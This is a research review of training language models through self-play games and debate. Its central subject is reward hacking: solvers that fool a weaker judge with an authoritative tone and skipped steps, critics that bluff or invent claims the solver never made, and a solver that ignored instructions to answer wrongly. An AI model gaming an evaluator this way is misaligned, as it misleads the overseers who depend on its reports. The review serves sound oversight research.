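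As a further control, Liu and colleagues varied the opponent. When the model played a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent, but its gains on the reasoning tests levelled off. When it played an earlier version of itself, it won only slightly more than half its games throughout, because the opponent improved at nearly the same pace. They conclude that the changing difficulty matters. The comparison supports using improving opponents over fixed ones, but because all the opponents were adversaries, it leaves open whether a cooperative partner that keeps improving would do as well. The researchers leave cooperative games to future work.

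Self-play between opponents also creates a technical problem, because the same model is learning to win from both sides. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, and a naive method would reward moves just because the model happened to go first. Liu and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average reward b for that game and role from the reward R:

A = R − b

Training then reinforces moves in proportion to A, which is how much better the player did than usual in its position. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank to almost nothing within about 100 training steps, and its score on the reasoning tests fell.

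### The same training with a cooperative game

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) add the missing cooperative game, Hanabi. They used the same method to train separate copies of Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, and another copy on all three. In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and share a point for every card they play correctly, so each has to work out why the other chose a particular hint.

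The researchers then tested the models on seven sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. The models answered alone, in Liang and colleagues' competitive debate, and in AutoGen, a system whose agents work on the answer together. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Trained on | Alone | Competitive debate | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No games | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
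| Tic-tac-toe | 63.54 | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Kuhn poker | 61.38 | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Hanabi | 62.05 | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| All three games | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games prepare a model for competitive systems and cooperative games for cooperative ones. The table only partly supports this. Both competitive specialists beat the Hanabi specialist in debate by about one point, but the poker specialist does as well as the Hanabi specialist in AutoGen.

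The differences also depend on the answers to a few test questions. Two of the seven tests are mathematics competitions with 30 and 40 problems, and each counts as much towards the average as tests with far more questions. The Hanabi specialist's lead over the tic-tac-toe specialist in AutoGen comes from two extra correct answers on each of these competitions. On the other five tests, the Hanabi specialist is level or slightly behind.

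The safer conclusion is that playing any of these games helped a little and competition had no general advantage over cooperation. Similarly, in Kim's pilot study of legal arguments, models trained with and without a live adversary did about equally well. The copy trained on all three games did best in both multi-agent systems, perhaps because the games teach different skills.

Examples from the models' reasoning suggest what these skills might be. As the second debater, the tic-tac-toe specialist wrote that its role was to find an alternative answer and convince the judge. When its partner in AutoGen answered without the usual signal for ending the conversation, the Hanabi specialist wrote that the partner might be unsure. Looking for an alternative helps if the first answer is wrong but gets in the way if it is right. Looking for signs that a partner is unsure helps an agent find doubts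 that nobody has stated. But the examples are hand-picked, and Yuan and colleagues did not count how often each specialist reasoned like this.

Yuan and colleagues also confirm the weakness of training against a fixed opponent. A tic-tac-toe specialist trained this way became better at tic-tac-toe than the self-play version but worse at Connect Four, a larger game of the same kind. A Kuhn poker specialist trained this way scored zero on every other game, including a larger form of poker.

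### Training on debates

The rules of tic-tac-toe determine who wins, regardless of how persuasive the players are. In a debate, a judge picks the winner, so a model can increase its reward either by arguing better or by exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

In an earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 8B to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. They rewarded each speech according to the judge's expected confidence in the debater's side, whether or not that side was right. The training still raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training a lone consultant to be persuasive had no such benefit. Double consultancy closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so most of debate's advantage came from letting the judge hear both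 sides, as in the experiments without training.

Those debaters argued for assigned answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, instead tested whether a critic can help a model learn to find the answers itself. They started from reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge model scores another model's work and the scores serve as the reward. Developers use RLAIF where no answer key exists. Its main weakness is reward hacking, in which the model learns to get high scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

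The researchers chose competition-style mathematics problems because they could measure the true accuracy, but they withheld the answers from the debate training. It worked like this:

1. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the solver, reasons privately and then writes a solution.
2. The same model, acting as the critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
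4. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six verdicts favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. Training updates the model in both roles, while the judge stays the same.

For comparison, they trained a solver without a critic, and another with the correct answers as the source of the reward. At their best, the solvers reached these accuracies on new problems:

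| Training | Peak accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| Judge only | 72.6 |
| Judge and critic | 74.7 |
| Correct answers | 77.3 |

Measured against what correct answers would have achieved, debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The difference after the peak matters more. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It adopted an authoritative tone, skipped difficult steps and wrote comments that imitated the judge's. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. A critic is therefore valuable where no answer key exists, because developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

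Some of this stability may come from slower learning. To keep training stable with two roles, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the model as a solver. A model that learns more slowly may take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they don't isolate the effect of the lower learning rate. However, debate also reached a higher peak, and its solver didn't develop the same tricks even late in training. A run with the lower rate and no critic would show how much the critic contributed.

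Debate's higher peak is also uncertain. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 per cent probability that it is higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison uses four debate runs and three runs without a critic.

Two simpler remedies failed. The solver learned to exploit the judge even faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one. Requiring short numbered steps made accuracy peak lower and then decline. In preliminary tests, allowing a draw did no better than training without a critic. Neither did using a fixed critic, so the critic, like the opponent in the games, apparently had to learn too.

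### A critic who learns to win

The critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects the solution, even when the solution is right. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but can also keep the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues expect a model trained on debates to exploit the judge unless the developers restrict the players.

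Changing the critic's instructions did not solve the problem. One version called the critic an honest broker and told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic told to make the strongest case against the solution. Training also overrode the solver's instructions when the researchers told it to give wrong answers. Right answers were easier to defend, so the solver learned to ignore the instruction and answer correctly.

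In collaborative debate, the prompt asks agents to concede good points. If developers trained such agents with a zero-sum reward, the agents would probably stop conceding, even when the prompt asked them to.

A weaker judge made matters worse. When the researchers took away the judge's private reasoning and limited its answer to fewer than fifty words, the critic often bluffed by claiming the solver had said things it hadn't. The judge's reliability and the solver's accuracy both held up best when the solver could rebut the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst without a critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by contrast, rebuttals made no difference to untrained models. The solver may need a rebuttal mainly after training has taught the critic to make things up.

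Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by another group, which also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. In that experiment, the solver's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, which made the judge less reliable. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the task partly explains the difference. The other group's model could already solve most of the easier problems, and the group had restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

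The solver's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse, because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 20 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones. A right answer still earns the solver four times as much reward on average, so it continues to learn mathematics even though the judge's verdicts are unreliable. Developers who only want a better solver can discard the critic after training, but its spurious objections make the debate itself a poor way to check answers.

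### What the reward measures

The most cooperative critic in these experiments is one whose reward depends on the truth. *MADA-RL* (2026) trains critics of this kind for small models. Several generators answer a question, and a critic reads their answers and gives its own. The main part of its training signal is

2 × (c − g)

where c is 1 if the critic is right and 0 if it is wrong, and g is the share of generators that are right. When three of four generators are right, a right critic gets 0.5 and a wrong one −1.5. When only one of four is right, a right critic gets 1.5 and a wrong one −0.5. The critic benefits most from being right where the others fail, but being right is always worth two points more than being wrong. It has no reason to attack a correct answer.

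The drawback is that somebody must know the answer. Kenton and colleagues also gave a critic an answer key and trained it while the solver stayed fixed. When rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, the critic learned to do so reasonably well. When rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly even with the key, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change.

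A truthful reward can also fail if the model is too weak for its role. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the prover-estimator debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had designed against obfuscated arguments. Stronger models supplied the reward by checking the simplest claims. The estimator's penalty was the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), so on average it did best by reporting its honest probability. The agents still ended up exploiting each other's weaknesses or exchanging uninformative messages. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, not just the model's size. But the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability even before training, so a single experiment with such a small model can't rule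 out size as the main cause.

In these experiments, models learned whatever earned the reward, which was often narrower than what the designers intended. Liao and colleagues' negotiators earned nothing without a valid agreement, so they learned to reach one, but their strategy hardly improved. Players in zero-sum games with fixed rules learned to examine cases and anticipate replies, because they could not persuade an opponent to give up a winning position. Hanabi players practised inferring what a partner knows, and improved about as much as the zero-sum players on general reasoning tests. Critics rewarded by a judge learned to find real gaps in a solution, but also to quibble and bluff.

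Competition is most useful in training when rules or an answer key determine the winner, or when the only available judge would be even easier to fool without an opponent. Cooperation works when the shared reward depends on a correct result. If the reward depended only on agreement, or on the approval of a judge who can be misled, partners would have as much reason as rivals to exploit that reward, and no reason to expose each other.
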